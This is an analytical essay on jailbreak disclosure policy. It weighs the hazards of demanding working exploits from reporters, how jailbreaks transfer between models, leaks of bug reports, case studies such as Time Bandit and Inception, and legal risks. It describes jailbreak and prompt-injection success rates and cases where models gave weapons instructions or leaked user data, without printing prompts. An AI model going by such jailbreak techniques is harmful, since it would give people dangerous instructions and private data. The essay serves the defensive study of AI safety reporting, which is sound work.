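If a developer can judge a failure from one conversation and its own logs, the reporter doesn't have to create anything new. To produce a working exploit, however, the reporter writes and refines prompts, collects answers, keeps notes, and sends much of this to people who may copy it again. Some of this material becomes useless once the developer fixes the failure, but correct instructions for a weapon stay dangerous as long as anyone has a copy.

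| Artifact | Who could misuse it | For how long | Does a fix remove the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Anyone who can use the model | Until the developer blocks it | On that model, but perhaps not on others |
| Model's answer | Anyone able to follow it, even without the model | Indefinitely, if it is a correct weapons protocol | No, though an answer about a software flaw loses value as people update the software |
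| Notes and screenshots | Anyone who gets into the reporter's devices or backups | Until the reporter deletes them | Partly, because notes on near misses could help someone find the next jailbreak |
| Submission | The developer's staff, or an intruder | As long as the developer keeps it | Only for the prompts in it |
| Copies at bounty platforms and contractors | Their staff, or an intruder | As long as each company keeps them | Only for the prompts in them |
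| Expert graders' copies | The graders, or anyone who obtains their files | As long as each grader keeps them | No, and the grader's comments may show which parts are right |

### Prompts that work on other models

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block a prompt for every user at once. It can't do this for models that people have already downloaded, or for other companies' models.

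How well a jailbreak prompt for one model works on others is uncertain. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 small models the same kind of safety training and tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on each. Even when two models were trained separately on the same data, the same one of 91 jailbreak templates worked best on both in only 27% of pairs. But the prompts that worked best on one model worked about 92% as often on a model trained on different data. A leaked prompt might therefore not be the best one for another model, but it could still work. These models were far smaller than commercial ones and had no separate filters, so 92% may be too high for prompts found on one company's model and used on another's.

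Strong jailbreaks seem more likely than weak ones to work on other models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that success on a second model depends on how strong the jailbreak is on the first and how similarly the two models represent text. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports a similar pattern for prompt injections. Attacks that hijacked GPT-5, the most robust model tested, worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that hijacked DeepSeek-R1. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, a developer that accepts only strong, reliable exploits is collecting the prompts most likely to work on its competitors' models.

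### Answers that stay dangerous

People can use an answer without access to the model that wrote it, so its danger depends mainly on whether it is correct, which is hard to judge. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) planted realistic mistakes in answers about chemical weapons and tested how many of them two automatic grading methods caught. Checking for expected technical terms caught only 10.5% of the mistakes, while comparing each answer with reference answers, step by step, caught 50.9%. A reporter with no training in chemistry would probably miss many of them too, so an answer that looks dangerous may be useless to an attacker.

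Harmful answers can also be used to train other models. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained open models on a protected model's answers to harmless chemistry questions. In one test, this closed about 40% of the gap on chemical weapons tasks between an open model and a more capable model without working safeguards. Training on harmful answers worked better. The models in the study are now old, but the gains were larger when a more capable model supplied the answers.

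Most of these experiments used about 5,000 examples, so the ten answers in a single report would probably add little to a training set. An archive of answers from hundreds of reporters would be more useful to someone training a model, and fixing the original model could not undo that training.

### Leaks from the people who hold reports

An NDA can't prevent theft or an accidental leak, and HackerOne, which handles bug reports for other companies, has had both. In 2019, it accidentally let an outsider read and modify some customers' bug reports, and paid them $20,000 for finding the problem, according to Information Security Buzz's *Comments On HackerOne Breach Lets Outside Hacker Read Customers’ Private Bug Reports* (2019). TechTarget's *HackerOne incident raises concerns for insider threats* describes a 2022 case in which an employee used the company's confidential reports for financial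 gain. Security Affairs reported that HackerOne found no evidence of further misuse and said it would isolate data to limit how much one insider could reach.

AI companies and their contractors have also exposed confidential files. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI, which prepares training data, left clients' documents in public Google Docs. The documents included 700 prompts for improving how xAI's models converse. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had left internal material in an unsecured data store.

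None of these incidents is known to have exposed jailbreak reports, and there is no documented case of a leaked one causing harm. This is only modestly reassuring, because developers keep submissions secret and investigators would struggle to trace an attack to one. The known misuse has come from other sources. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, and that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X. The *Public Disclosures* page of 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty platform for AI flaws, also routinely summarizes jailbreaks that worked on several models.

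The closest precedent for a harmful leak comes from software. Microsoft gives security companies early details of flaws in its products so they can prepare defenses. In 2021, it suspected that at least two Chinese partners had leaked details about its Exchange servers, leading to a global hacking campaign. In 2025, after attackers breached more than 400 organizations through flaws in its SharePoint software, Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked details of those flaws. It had "multiple working theories" about the cause, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

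Microsoft responded by no longer sending proof-of-concept code to partners in countries where the law makes them report flaws to the government. Under Microsoft's current rules, these partners get a general written description six hours before the patch, while its most trusted partners receive guidance days ahead. Microsoft evidently considers a working exploit more dangerous to share than a description, even with companies that have signed an NDA.

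### What published exploits do to software attacks

A leaked jailbreak report might have an effect like publishing an exploit for a software flaw. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* describes a study by the security company Kenna and the Cyentia Institute. When exploit code came out before a patch, attackers stayed ahead of defenders for 98 days. Flaws with both public exploit code and known attacks were exploited 15 times as often as other flaws, and against six times as many companies.

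Those figures don't prove that publication caused the attacks, since people are more likely to write exploits for flaws that attackers already find attractive. Publication might also make attacks easier to detect, as Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* notes about related research. The Kenna study found little evidence of earlier detection.

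The data are also unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) found in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* that one of their data sources had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack. Such entries made up 40% of the attack dates in their first measurement. Anyone who used such data to study whether publication leads to attacks would find a link even if none existed.

Better evidence comes from following the same flaws over time. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study by Bilge and Dumitraş of 18 flaws that attackers had been using in secret. After the flaws became public, attacks increased by up to 100,000 times. This supports the worry about leaks, but the study measured the effect of disclosing a flaw, and a disclosure may not include a working exploit.

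Most exploits never lead to attacks that anyone detects. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, calls public exploit code and real attacks "only loosely linked". Mosk studied firms to which Anthropic had given early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding software flaws. Of these firms' flaws published from January 2024 to March 2026, 4.6% had public exploit code by October 2026 and attackers had exploited 2.4%. For 57% of the exploited flaws, attacks had begun by the day the flaw became public. After the firms got the model, the number of flaws they disclosed more than doubled relative to Chinese firms, but the number exploited did not change relative to other large firms. Finding and disclosing more flaws therefore need not lead to more attacks if the people who find them can also fix them.

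Public exploits can help defenders too. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) examined 45 software flaws. For 33 of them, exploit code was public before any rule for detecting attacks, by a median of 22 days. The researchers built a tool that turns such code into detection rules. A reporter who sends a prompt privately to an AI developer can provide a similar benefit without giving the prompt to attackers.

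### Proof of a bypass and proof of uplift

A reporter can prove that a safeguard failed by showing that the model answered a request it should have refused, even if the answer is incomplete or wrong. Proving uplift is more hazardous because the answer has to be complete and accurate enough for an attacker to use, and an expert usually has to check it.

The draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks gives reporters a reason to produce such evidence. Under Anthropic's definition, a jailbreak scores lower on capability gain if only some of its outputs work and an expert has to pick them out. A reporter who wants a high rating would therefore benefit from refining the technique until its outputs work without an expert, but an attacker who obtained it would then not have to do that refining.

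Checking whether dangerous answers would work creates further hazards. If someone stole a set of weapons protocols, a grader's comments could show them which ones would work, if any. To test their grading methods, Kaunismaa and colleagues had chemical weapons experts from the contractor Surge AI read 120 pairs of answers and judge which in each pair would help an attacker more. They also used jailbroken models to write the reference answers and do the automatic grading, which produced more dangerous text.

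Automatic grading could reduce the number of people who see such text. The step-by-step method agreed with the experts 88% of the time, compared with 75% for the method based on technical terms. But always choosing the longer answer matched the experts 72% of the time, so a grader can appear fairly accurate without evaluating any chemistry.

Proving that a jailbreak is general leaves behind more dangerous material than proving a bypass, but less than proving uplift. When OpenAI cut its biology bounty from ten questions to five, it halved the number of harmful answers a winner had to collect. An earlier round, the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*, also offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten questions answered using several prompts, so even people without a universal jailbreak had a reason to collect all ten answers.

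Answers collected to show that an exploit works broadly can also be more dangerous together than separately. Anthropic points out that when an attack takes several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover them all. Someone who proves breadth by asking about each step of a process may end up with most of the process in one file.

### How quickly copies add up

The student who got whole essays from a homework helper is a harmless example. Suppose the chat service logs every essay, and each essay the student submits is also stored on the student's laptop, on the bounty platform and in the developer's files. There would then be four copies of each submitted essay, not counting backups.

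| Level of proof | What happens at this level | Different essays so far | Copies so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described | The student gets one essay and describes it in an email | 1 | 1 |
| Shown | The student submits the transcript | 1 | 4 |
| Repeatable | Staff run the student's prompt ten times and get eight essays, which stay in the log | 9 | 12 |
| General | The student gets nine more essays on other subjects and submits them | 18 | 48 |
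| Shown to give real help | Three teachers each receive the student's ten essays to grade | 18 | 78 |

Proving that the failure is repeatable, once it has been shown, adds little dangerous material in this case, because an unredacted transcript already contains the prompt and the eight new essays never leave the developer's servers. The large increase comes when the student has to prove that the failure is general. Proving real help adds 30 more copies, all held by people outside the company, and the teachers' corrections would show someone cheating which essays to hand in. A real comparison would also need essays by students who had only a library. In a weapons study, the group without the model would also be compiling dangerous instructions.

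### What the proof rule adds

Someone who reports a jailbreak usually has a working prompt before any developer asks for one, and has probably read the answer. Proof rules are therefore responsible only for the extra answers, refinement and copying that wouldn't have happened without them.

How much this matters depends on how long the material stays dangerous. Suppose that each holder of a copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting it reach someone who would misuse it. (All figures in this example are invented.) In the first case below, a reporter who already has a prompt sends it through a bounty platform, and the developer blocks it within 30 days. The rule adds only the platform's copy and the developer's. In the other two cases, a reporter who began with one incomplete answer has to collect ten complete weapons protocols, which three outside experts then check. The reporter, the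 platform, the developer and each expert now hold copies.

| Case | New places holding a copy | Time in danger | Chance of reaching a misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, blocked after 30 days | 2 | 30 days | About 1 in 6,000 |
| Ten checked protocols, kept for ten years | 6 | 10 years | About 1 in 17 |
| Ten checked protocols, deleted after 90 days | 6 | 90 days | About 1 in 700 |

On these figures, protocols that are kept are more than 350 times as likely as the prompt to reach someone who would misuse them, and they would also be more useful to that person. Deleting the protocols quickly removes most of the difference, but only if every holder does so.

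The extra danger is also small when jailbreaks are easy to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. One more leaked prompt for either of those two models would give attackers little. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for an ordinary jailbreak, while OpenAI pays $50,000 for a universal one in biology. The difference in price suggests that a leak of the universal biology jailbreak would be a much greater loss.

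Asking for too little proof can also be dangerous. If a developer ignores a report that only describes a jailbreak, the jailbreak keeps working for anyone else who finds it. Blocking it a month earlier is worth having two extra copies of the prompt.

The objection is weaker for contests because many participants start without a working prompt, so the contest causes them to produce dangerous answers. Participants in Anthropic's ten-question contest, for example, may have left partial answers behind even when they failed. A developer can defend this as a harm worth accepting to find jailbreaks before attackers do, but it can't argue that the material would have existed anyway.

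The objection fails almost completely for someone who comes across a dangerous answer by accident. That person has one transcript and no jailbreak. If the developer wants proof that the failure is repeatable, general and useful to an attacker, the reporter has to learn how to get weapons instructions out of a model.

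## Whether proof demands discourage reports

A person who would have to learn how to get weapons instructions out of a model to prove a failure may decide not to report anything. It is unclear how often this happens. In most documented cases, the finder had plenty of evidence but faced a different obstacle, such as a program that excluded jailbreaks, an NDA or a lack of response. But those cases come from people who persisted long enough to complain in public, so they leave out anyone who gave up earlier.

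### How deterrence would work

Proving that a failure is real takes time, even for a skilled researcher. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* appears to be Barton-Cooper's own account of the jailbreak he reported to xAI. The author noticed the problem on September 9, 2025, during other safety work. Making the jailbreak reliable on one model took two to three hours, and confirming that it worked on three of four leading models took roughly three days. Someone with no experience would need much longer, and nobody pays for that time unless a bounty program admits the person and accepts the finding.

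Repeated testing also puts the reporter's account at risk, because each attempt breaks the developer's usage policy. When CERT/CC tested a ChatGPT jailbreak, ChatGPT removed the prompt as a policy violation and then answered it anyway, several times in a row. An ordinary user who did the same to prove the failure was repeatable would accumulate violations, and a ban would end their testing. Some people also won't want to read, store or send the answers.

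Doubt about the response makes all these costs harder to justify. A reporter who weighs them up will supply proof only if:

q × V > T + R

Here q is the chance that the report leads to a fix, V is the hours of work the reporter would give for a fix, T is the hours the proof takes, and R is the harm from risks such as a ban, also measured in hours. In an invented example, a reporter would give 40 hours for a guaranteed fix. A description takes one hour, a reliable prompt takes eight, and results across many topics take 30. If R is zero, the reporter's choice depends on how likely the developer is to act.

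| Chance of a fix | Most time worth spending | Strongest evidence the reporter would supply |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48 minutes | None |
| 10% | 4 hours | A description |
| 30% | 12 hours | A reliable prompt |
| 80% | 32 hours | Results across many topics |

If further testing also carried a risk of a ban that the reporter would spend five hours to avoid, a 30% chance of a fix would no longer justify building the prompt.

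The same demand for proof can deter reports at a company that ignores them and have little effect at one that reliably fixes problems, because a reporter who expects no answer will find even a light requirement too much. This makes it hard to separate the effect of proof rules from the effect of companies not responding.

A clear demand can also encourage reports. If a reliable prompt raised the chance of a fix from 10% to 50%, this reporter would spend seven more hours for a benefit they value at 16 hours of work. But the reporter has to know that the developer wants a prompt and will act on it, and few intake policies make either point clear.

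### The Time Bandit report

In November 2024, David Kuszmar, a freelance AI security researcher, found a jailbreak known as Time Bandit that could get ChatGPT to give instructions for making weapons, drugs and malware. According to heise online's *ChatGPT: "Timebandit" gap turns AI into a willing malware assistant*, Kuszmar contacted OpenAI soon afterwards. The company referred him to Bugcrowd, but he thought the finding was too sensitive for a third-party platform. The FBI and other US authorities showed no interest. He tried OpenAI again with the news site BleepingComputer, but that also failed.

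Kuszmar then went to CERT/CC, which reached OpenAI on December 16, 2024, according to its note *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability* (2025). Kuszmar had found the jailbreak sometime in November, 16 to 45 days earlier. CERT/CC published the note on January 30, 2025, 45 days after notifying OpenAI, and wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the problem. An OpenAI spokesperson thanked Kuszmar for disclosing it. According to heise online, BleepingComputer found that the jailbreak still worked with a few small changes.

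Having to produce proof did not stop Kuszmar. He had a working exploit, and CERT/CC evidently received enough detail to reproduce it. He objected to who would hold the evidence. CERT/CC is also a third party, so he was willing to use an intermediary, but not the one OpenAI had chosen. His case gives limited support to the worry about handling dangerous content, because a requirement to send such material through a particular company delayed his report but did not prevent it.

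He might have failed at Bugcrowd anyway. Security Affairs' *Hacker tricked ChatGPT into providing detailed instructions to make a homemade bomb* describes how a hacker called Amadon reported a jailbreak through OpenAI's bug bounty program there. The reply was that the problem concerned model safety and did not fit the program's criteria. An explosives expert consulted by TechCrunch confirmed that ChatGPT's instructions could produce a bomb. That is far more evidence than most people who report failures could offer, but it would not have changed a decision about scope.

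### The Inception complaint

Kuszmar also found a jailbreak called Inception. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight companies' services as affected, including Anthropic's Claude. CERT/CC notified Anthropic on March 6, 2025 and published its findings 50 days later. It considered the jailbreak low in severity on its own but more worrying because nearly the same wording worked on so many services.

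CERT/CC wrote that various companies had sent statements and changed their services, but the only company statement it published came from DeepSeek. DeepSeek objected that the supposed internal details in the example were hallucinations and that the finding was a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture. It still promised to keep improving the model's protections. A more careful demonstration might have answered the objection about hallucinations, but probably not the one about the finding being only a jailbreak.

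On December 5, 2026, iGuRu.gr, a Greek technology site, reported a researcher's complaint that Inception still worked on Claude. The researcher is evidently Kuszmar, because CERT/CC credits him with finding Inception and the site links to his July 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum. He said he had found seven jailbreaks for large language models, two of which worked on Claude, and that Anthropic marked both "resolved" after he reported them. He said he tried Inception again a few days before Anthropic went public, and exactly the same prompts worked. He also said Anthropic had not answered his reports.

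This is only one side's account, and "resolved" may have been true of the models Anthropic offered when it closed the report, since a later model could have brought the failure back. CERT/CC's low severity rating also suggests Anthropic may have had more urgent work. But if Kuszmar is right, lack of proof can't explain the silence, because Anthropic already had the prompts and its staff could have rerun them in minutes. Kuszmar reported both Time Bandit and Inception, so the two cases reflect the experience of one unusually persistent reporter.

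### Barton-Cooper and the automated reply

Barton-Cooper's October 2025 report to xAI is harder to interpret. He sent redacted screenshots, and the company never asked for more. Its staff may have found the screenshots too weak to pursue, or may never have read them.

They may also have acted on the report without telling him. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* reports that Grok 4, then xAI's model, was among the easiest to jailbreak in late 2025. In later tests, newer Grok models resisted the same jailbreak much better, although Grok 4.5 gave one partly complete harmful answer. He thinks xAI may have fixed this particular problem, but has no confirmation. Its general safeguards may have improved instead.

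People deciding whether to report a failure can't tell a silent fix from no fix. Someone who hears only that Barton-Cooper got an automated reply will think a report to SpaceXAI is unlikely to achieve anything, even if the true chance is high. Silence can therefore discourage reports even at a company that reads them all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that they have needed personal contacts on the right teams to draw attention to their findings, and most outsiders don't have such contacts.

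### Scope, NDAs and silence as rival causes

The most direct evidence of skilled people being deterred concerns NDAs. When OpenAI announced its biology bounty for GPT-5.5, the comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, were largely critical. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one person who was interested in the work but thought that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". This person objected to the NDA, not to the five questions that participants had to get answered. However, a forum comment is weak evidence of what someone would have done, and this person might not have applied under any terms.

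Another complaint on the forum is that participants have no recourse if OpenAI rejects their submission. Someone could spend weeks building a universal jailbreak, have it graded as insufficient, and still be unable to discuss it. The amount of proof required matters more under those terms because the reporter alone bears the consequences of a wrong decision.

Eligibility rules exclude people before anyone considers their evidence. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, Anthropic's program for universal biology jailbreaks, which offers rewards of up to $35,000, is open only to people with relevant experience who apply or are invited. A nurse who came across a dangerous answer would not qualify, however good the evidence.

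Even a demonstrated flaw of a familiar kind can go unfixed. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, found a way to make Grok leak users' chats and other personal data. Grok's developer learned of the flaw in June 2026, and Grok was still leaking data when the news came out in August. Nothing in the account suggests that engineers were waiting for better proof, and they may have been working on a difficult repair.

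Another group had a much better experience. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* describes how researchers recovered the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (discussed in Willison, 2026). All three companies acknowledged the report, and the researchers could not repeat their attacks afterwards. The team had reproducible results, but its finding also threatened something the companies wanted to protect for commercial reasons. OpenAI, at least, had also asked people to report leaks of company secrets.

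The table sets out the main obstacle in each case and whether asking for less proof would probably have removed it.

| Case | Main obstacle | Would a lower proof burden have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Amadon's bomb instructions, OpenAI | Excluded scope | No |
| Time Bandit, OpenAI | A channel that Kuszmar did not trust with the material | Possibly, if OpenAI had accepted a description first |
| Inception, Anthropic | No answer, by Kuszmar's account | No, because Anthropic already had the prompts |
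| Barton-Cooper's screenshots, xAI | Only an automated reply | Unknown, because xAI never said what it needed |
| Utevsky's data leak, Grok | No completed fix after about two months | Probably not |
| Forum user's interest in the GPT-5.5 biology bounty | NDA | No |
| Hidden reasoning, three companies | None reported | No need |

On this evidence, scope limits, NDAs and silence obstruct skilled reporters more often than proof demands do. Nearly everyone in the table could produce a working exploit, so a requirement to supply one was little obstacle to them. It would be hardest on ordinary users, who can't easily turn a transcript into a reliable prompt, but none of these cases involves such a person. Someone who abandons a report because the form requires a proof of concept leaves no public record.

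If a company doesn't publish a standard of proof and doesn't reply to a report, the reporter may assume that the evidence was too weak and spend another month strengthening it, or may assume that nobody reads the reports and stop. Publishing a minimum standard would prevent the first misunderstanding but not the second.

### What discouraged finders do instead

Some finders publish what they find, often on X. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a recent case, in which an independent researcher published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, as a warning about companies that overreach with legal threats or break good-faith commitments. In *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude*, a GitHub user called AIM-Nelson published what they described as a universal jailbreak after "94 Days of Non-Response". The 94 days is AIM-Nelson's own count. If it is accurate, they waited about as long as coordinated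 disclosure customarily allows, so publishing was closer to acting on an expired deadline than to refusing to cooperate.

Publication can get attention that a private report does not. Pliny the Liberator's screenshots of Fable 5 did not meet any bounty's standard of proof, yet Anthropic examined the answers and responded to the claim in public. Barton-Cooper's private screenshots went to a different company, so the cases are only loosely comparable. But a finder who knows of both could reasonably conclude that publicity works better than a stronger exploit. If the finder publishes, the public, including attackers, gets the material at the same time as the developer.

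Others publish a record of their complaints. In January 2026, an independent researcher posted *Copies of reporting attempts of actively exploitable universal zero-day level exploits*, a collection of reports to Google, Anthropic, xAI and several US agencies. The researcher wrote that the flaws affected every production model and that nobody could patch them. The public description doesn't establish this. A developer that receives such a claim has good reason to ask for evidence, but a sincere reporter who can't supply it safely may see the request as another refusal.

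Finders can also disclose that a jailbreak exists while withholding the means to use it. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* presents results without the prompt and offers developers and government AI safety institutes a fuller private report on request. The study still required a great deal of dangerous testing. It tested 179 forbidden requests on 23 models, most of which were run in two modes, for a total of more than 7,500 attempts with the jailbreak. No developer had asked for that much. Readers and other researchers want proof too, so a finder who goes public may face a heavier burden of proof than a developer would have imposed.

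None of these finders is known to have sold a jailbreak, though a seller would have reason to hide it. Anthropic's warning about such sales is plausible, but it is more about pay than proof, since asking for less evidence would not satisfy someone who wants money.

Stopping is the least visible response and may be the most common. The forum user who objected to the NDA may be an example. Being ignored leads some people to look for more vulnerabilities instead. Kuszmar kept looking after months of difficulty with Time Bandit, and by July 2026 he was writing about vulnerabilities in nearly all the major models. In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), he called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale safety research.

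### Data that would show an effect

Developers could learn a lot by comparing the number of valid reports they receive before and after changing their proof rules. A stricter rule will almost always reduce total submissions, but many of the lost reports will be junk. Counting valid reports from people without security experience would be especially useful, since they are the most likely to stop reporting.

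Past rule changes are hard to interpret because other things changed at the same time. When OpenAI made its biology bounty permanent in July 2026, it also doubled the reward, so either change could explain any rise in submissions. The end of curl's bounty is also hard to interpret because it coincided with better AI tools.

A comparison with another developer would help. Suppose one company relaxes its proof rule and its valid reports rise from 40 to 60 a quarter, while reports at a similar company that kept its rule rise from 40 to 50. About half of the first company's increase would probably have happened anyway, and the new rule might explain the other ten or so reports.

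Dangerous jailbreaks are also so rare that chance can hide a real effect. Suppose a developer receives ten valid reports a quarter and a stricter proof requirement cuts the true rate to seven. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the developer would need almost four years of data from before the change, enough to collect about 150 valid reports, and the same length of time after it. The models and reporters would have changed by then, so several developers would have to pool their figures to detect the drop sooner.

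An experiment with the reporting form would be quicker. A developer could require a proof of concept from half of the form's visitors and let the other half send whatever they had. It would count the completed forms from each group, then investigate both sets of reports in the same way to see how many were valid. If the second group sent many more valid reports, the requirement was discouraging people from reporting real failures. If the second group sent only more invalid reports, the developer would have evidence for keeping the requirement.

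Developers could also reopen a random sample of reports closed for lack of proof and check them against server logs. This would help estimate how often triage closes valid reports, which partly shapes whether people expect their own reports to be accepted. It would not count people who never sent a report.

Surveys are the best way to reach people who found a problem and told nobody. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, organized a survey of security researchers in 2016, and Akgul and colleagues surveyed bounty hunters in 2023. Both surveys came before the jailbreak bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic now run, so they don't show how people respond to those programs' demands for proof.

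A survey about AI failures would have to ask about each obstacle separately. To learn about proof demands, it could ask whether the person gave up because a developer wanted evidence that they could not produce or did not want to create. Other questions could cover fear of a lawsuit, fear of a ban, unpaid work, and earlier reports that went unanswered. Because many people will have met several of these obstacles, the survey should also ask which single change would have led them to report.

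## Legal risks of producing and sending proof

Someone who finds a dangerous answer and tells nobody may fear being sued, being arrested or losing their account. Losing the account is the most likely, because a developer can close one in minutes without giving a reason, while a lawsuit would be expensive and lose it goodwill, and only a prosecutor can bring criminal charges. Building a working exploit often adds to these risks, mainly because it requires breaking rules repeatedly, whereas describing a failure in words rarely does. When the failure involves images of child sexual abuse, producing the proof can itself be a crime.

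### Bans and breach of contract

Anyone who breaks a developer's usage policy by asking for harmful output also breaks the terms of service, the contract that users accept when they sign up. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developer can then close the account or sue. These rules apply to researchers too. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Stanford HAI, 2025) reports that companies didn't let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security. Yet in July 2023, many leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

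Someone who gets a dangerous answer during ordinary use has probably not broken the developer's terms of service, and describing the answer doesn't break them either. Turning the answer into a working exploit means breaking them deliberately and repeatedly. Suppose, for illustration, that each forbidden request has a 0.5% chance of getting the account suspended. The chance of suspension is then about 39% after 100 requests and about 92% after 500. The real risk may rise faster, because a developer can count earlier violations against an account.

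A suspension can disrupt more than one of a professional researcher's projects, since they may need the same account for other work. Longpre and colleagues write that researchers may therefore study milder problems or share findings only with close contacts. They base this on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, which are good evidence that the worry exists but not of how common it is.

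A lawsuit for breach of contract is much less likely. To recover much money, the developer would have to show that the breach caused it a loss, and one person's test requests cost it very little. The developer would have a stronger case against someone who published a working prompt that attackers then used. Sending the prompt only to the developer avoids that risk.

Participants in closed bounties may face legal risk even if they withhold the exploit. Under OpenAI's NDA for its biology bounty, just telling someone that a jailbreak exists could be a breach.

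### Jailbreaks and anti-hacking law

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. Companies can also sue under it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Someone who types a forbidden question into their own chatbot account hasn't clearly exceeded their access, because the account lets them send prompts. A developer could argue that its safeguards close off part of the system and that a jailbreak breaks into that part, but this argument is harder to make about a model's answers than about stored files.

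Continuing to test after a ban could carry more legal risk than the original jailbreak did. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that a company had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. A banned reporter who opened a new account to finish proving a failure could face a similar claim.

The legal risk also depends on what the exploit does. If a chatbot accidentally leaks another customer's data, the person who sees it can describe what happened and stop. Making it leak again to prove the failure to a triager means deliberately obtaining someone else's data, which looks much more like conventional hacking than asking a chemistry question does. Reporters can reduce this risk by testing on a second account of their own, but only if they can control which account's data leaks.

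In 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Under its definition, which Longpre and colleagues quote, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must also try to avoid harming anyone and use the findings mainly to promote security or safety. A person who privately sends a developer a redacted report comes closer to meeting the last two conditions than one who circulates a full set of weapons instructions.

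It is less clear whether a jailbreak is a "security flaw" under this definition. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says the department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI. The policy also guides only federal prosecutors, so it doesn't prevent state charges or a lawsuit by the developer.

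### The 2024 copyright decision

Another US law, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), forbids people to bypass technical controls on access to copyrighted works, including software. AI researchers asked for an exemption, which the Librarian of Congress denied in 2024. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, consider the reasoning good news. The Copyright Office, which advised the Librarian, concluded that three common techniques don't violate Section 1201 by themselves:

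- using prompts to get past a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban
- bypassing limits on how quickly a user can send requests

Geiger and Chopra are not neutral, since the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group closely tied to the center, had asked for this clarification. But the reasoning helps reporters. If using a jailbreak prompt isn't illegal circumvention, sending the prompt to the developer should add no risk, so a working exploit is about as safe to send as a description, at least under Section 1201.

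The decision leaves other legal risks in place. The Copyright Office thinks that opening a new account doesn't violate Section 1201, but whether it violates the CFAA remains unsettled. A researcher who breaks encryption to study a model for discrimination or inaccuracy may still violate Section 1201, because the existing exemption is for security research. The next round of exemptions isn't due until 2027. When Geiger and Chopra wrote about the decision, they said the Justice Department was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws, but HackerOne was still pointing to a lack of guidance in January 2026.

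### Images that are illegal to make or keep

In the UK, it is already illegal to create, possess or distribute images of child sexual abuse, including those made with AI, according to a UK government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. A reporter who prompts an image generator again to confirm the failure could commit one offense by making the image, another by keeping it and a third by sending it to the developer. Describing the failure in words avoids creating or sending more images, but it doesn't undo an offense already committed.

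The prompt might be illegal too. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offense to make, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images or help create them. A "thing" can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form". Read literally, this definition could include a saved prompt that reliably makes an ordinary model produce such images, and emailing the prompt to a developer could count as supplying it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

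Prosecutors may never use the offense this way. According to the factsheet, the offense targets offenders who optimize AI models to produce abuse images and will not criminalize AI developers. People who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime also have a defense, but they must prove that this was their purpose. The offense was not yet in force in August 2026. Even so, a cautious lawyer would probably tell a reporter to describe this kind of failure to the authorities rather than build an exploit.

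US federal law also covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child. People charged with possession have a narrow defense if they had fewer than three images, promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, and let no one outside law enforcement see them. A reporter who sent an image to an AI developer could therefore lose this defense, which gives developers a strong reason never to ask for the image.

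### The UK's plan for authorized testers

The same laws can stop developers from checking a report. In November 2025, the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* acknowledged that companies that wanted to test whether a model could produce abuse images were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". They therefore could not confirm that their safeguards worked. A working exploit would be of limited use to a developer whose staff could not lawfully run it.

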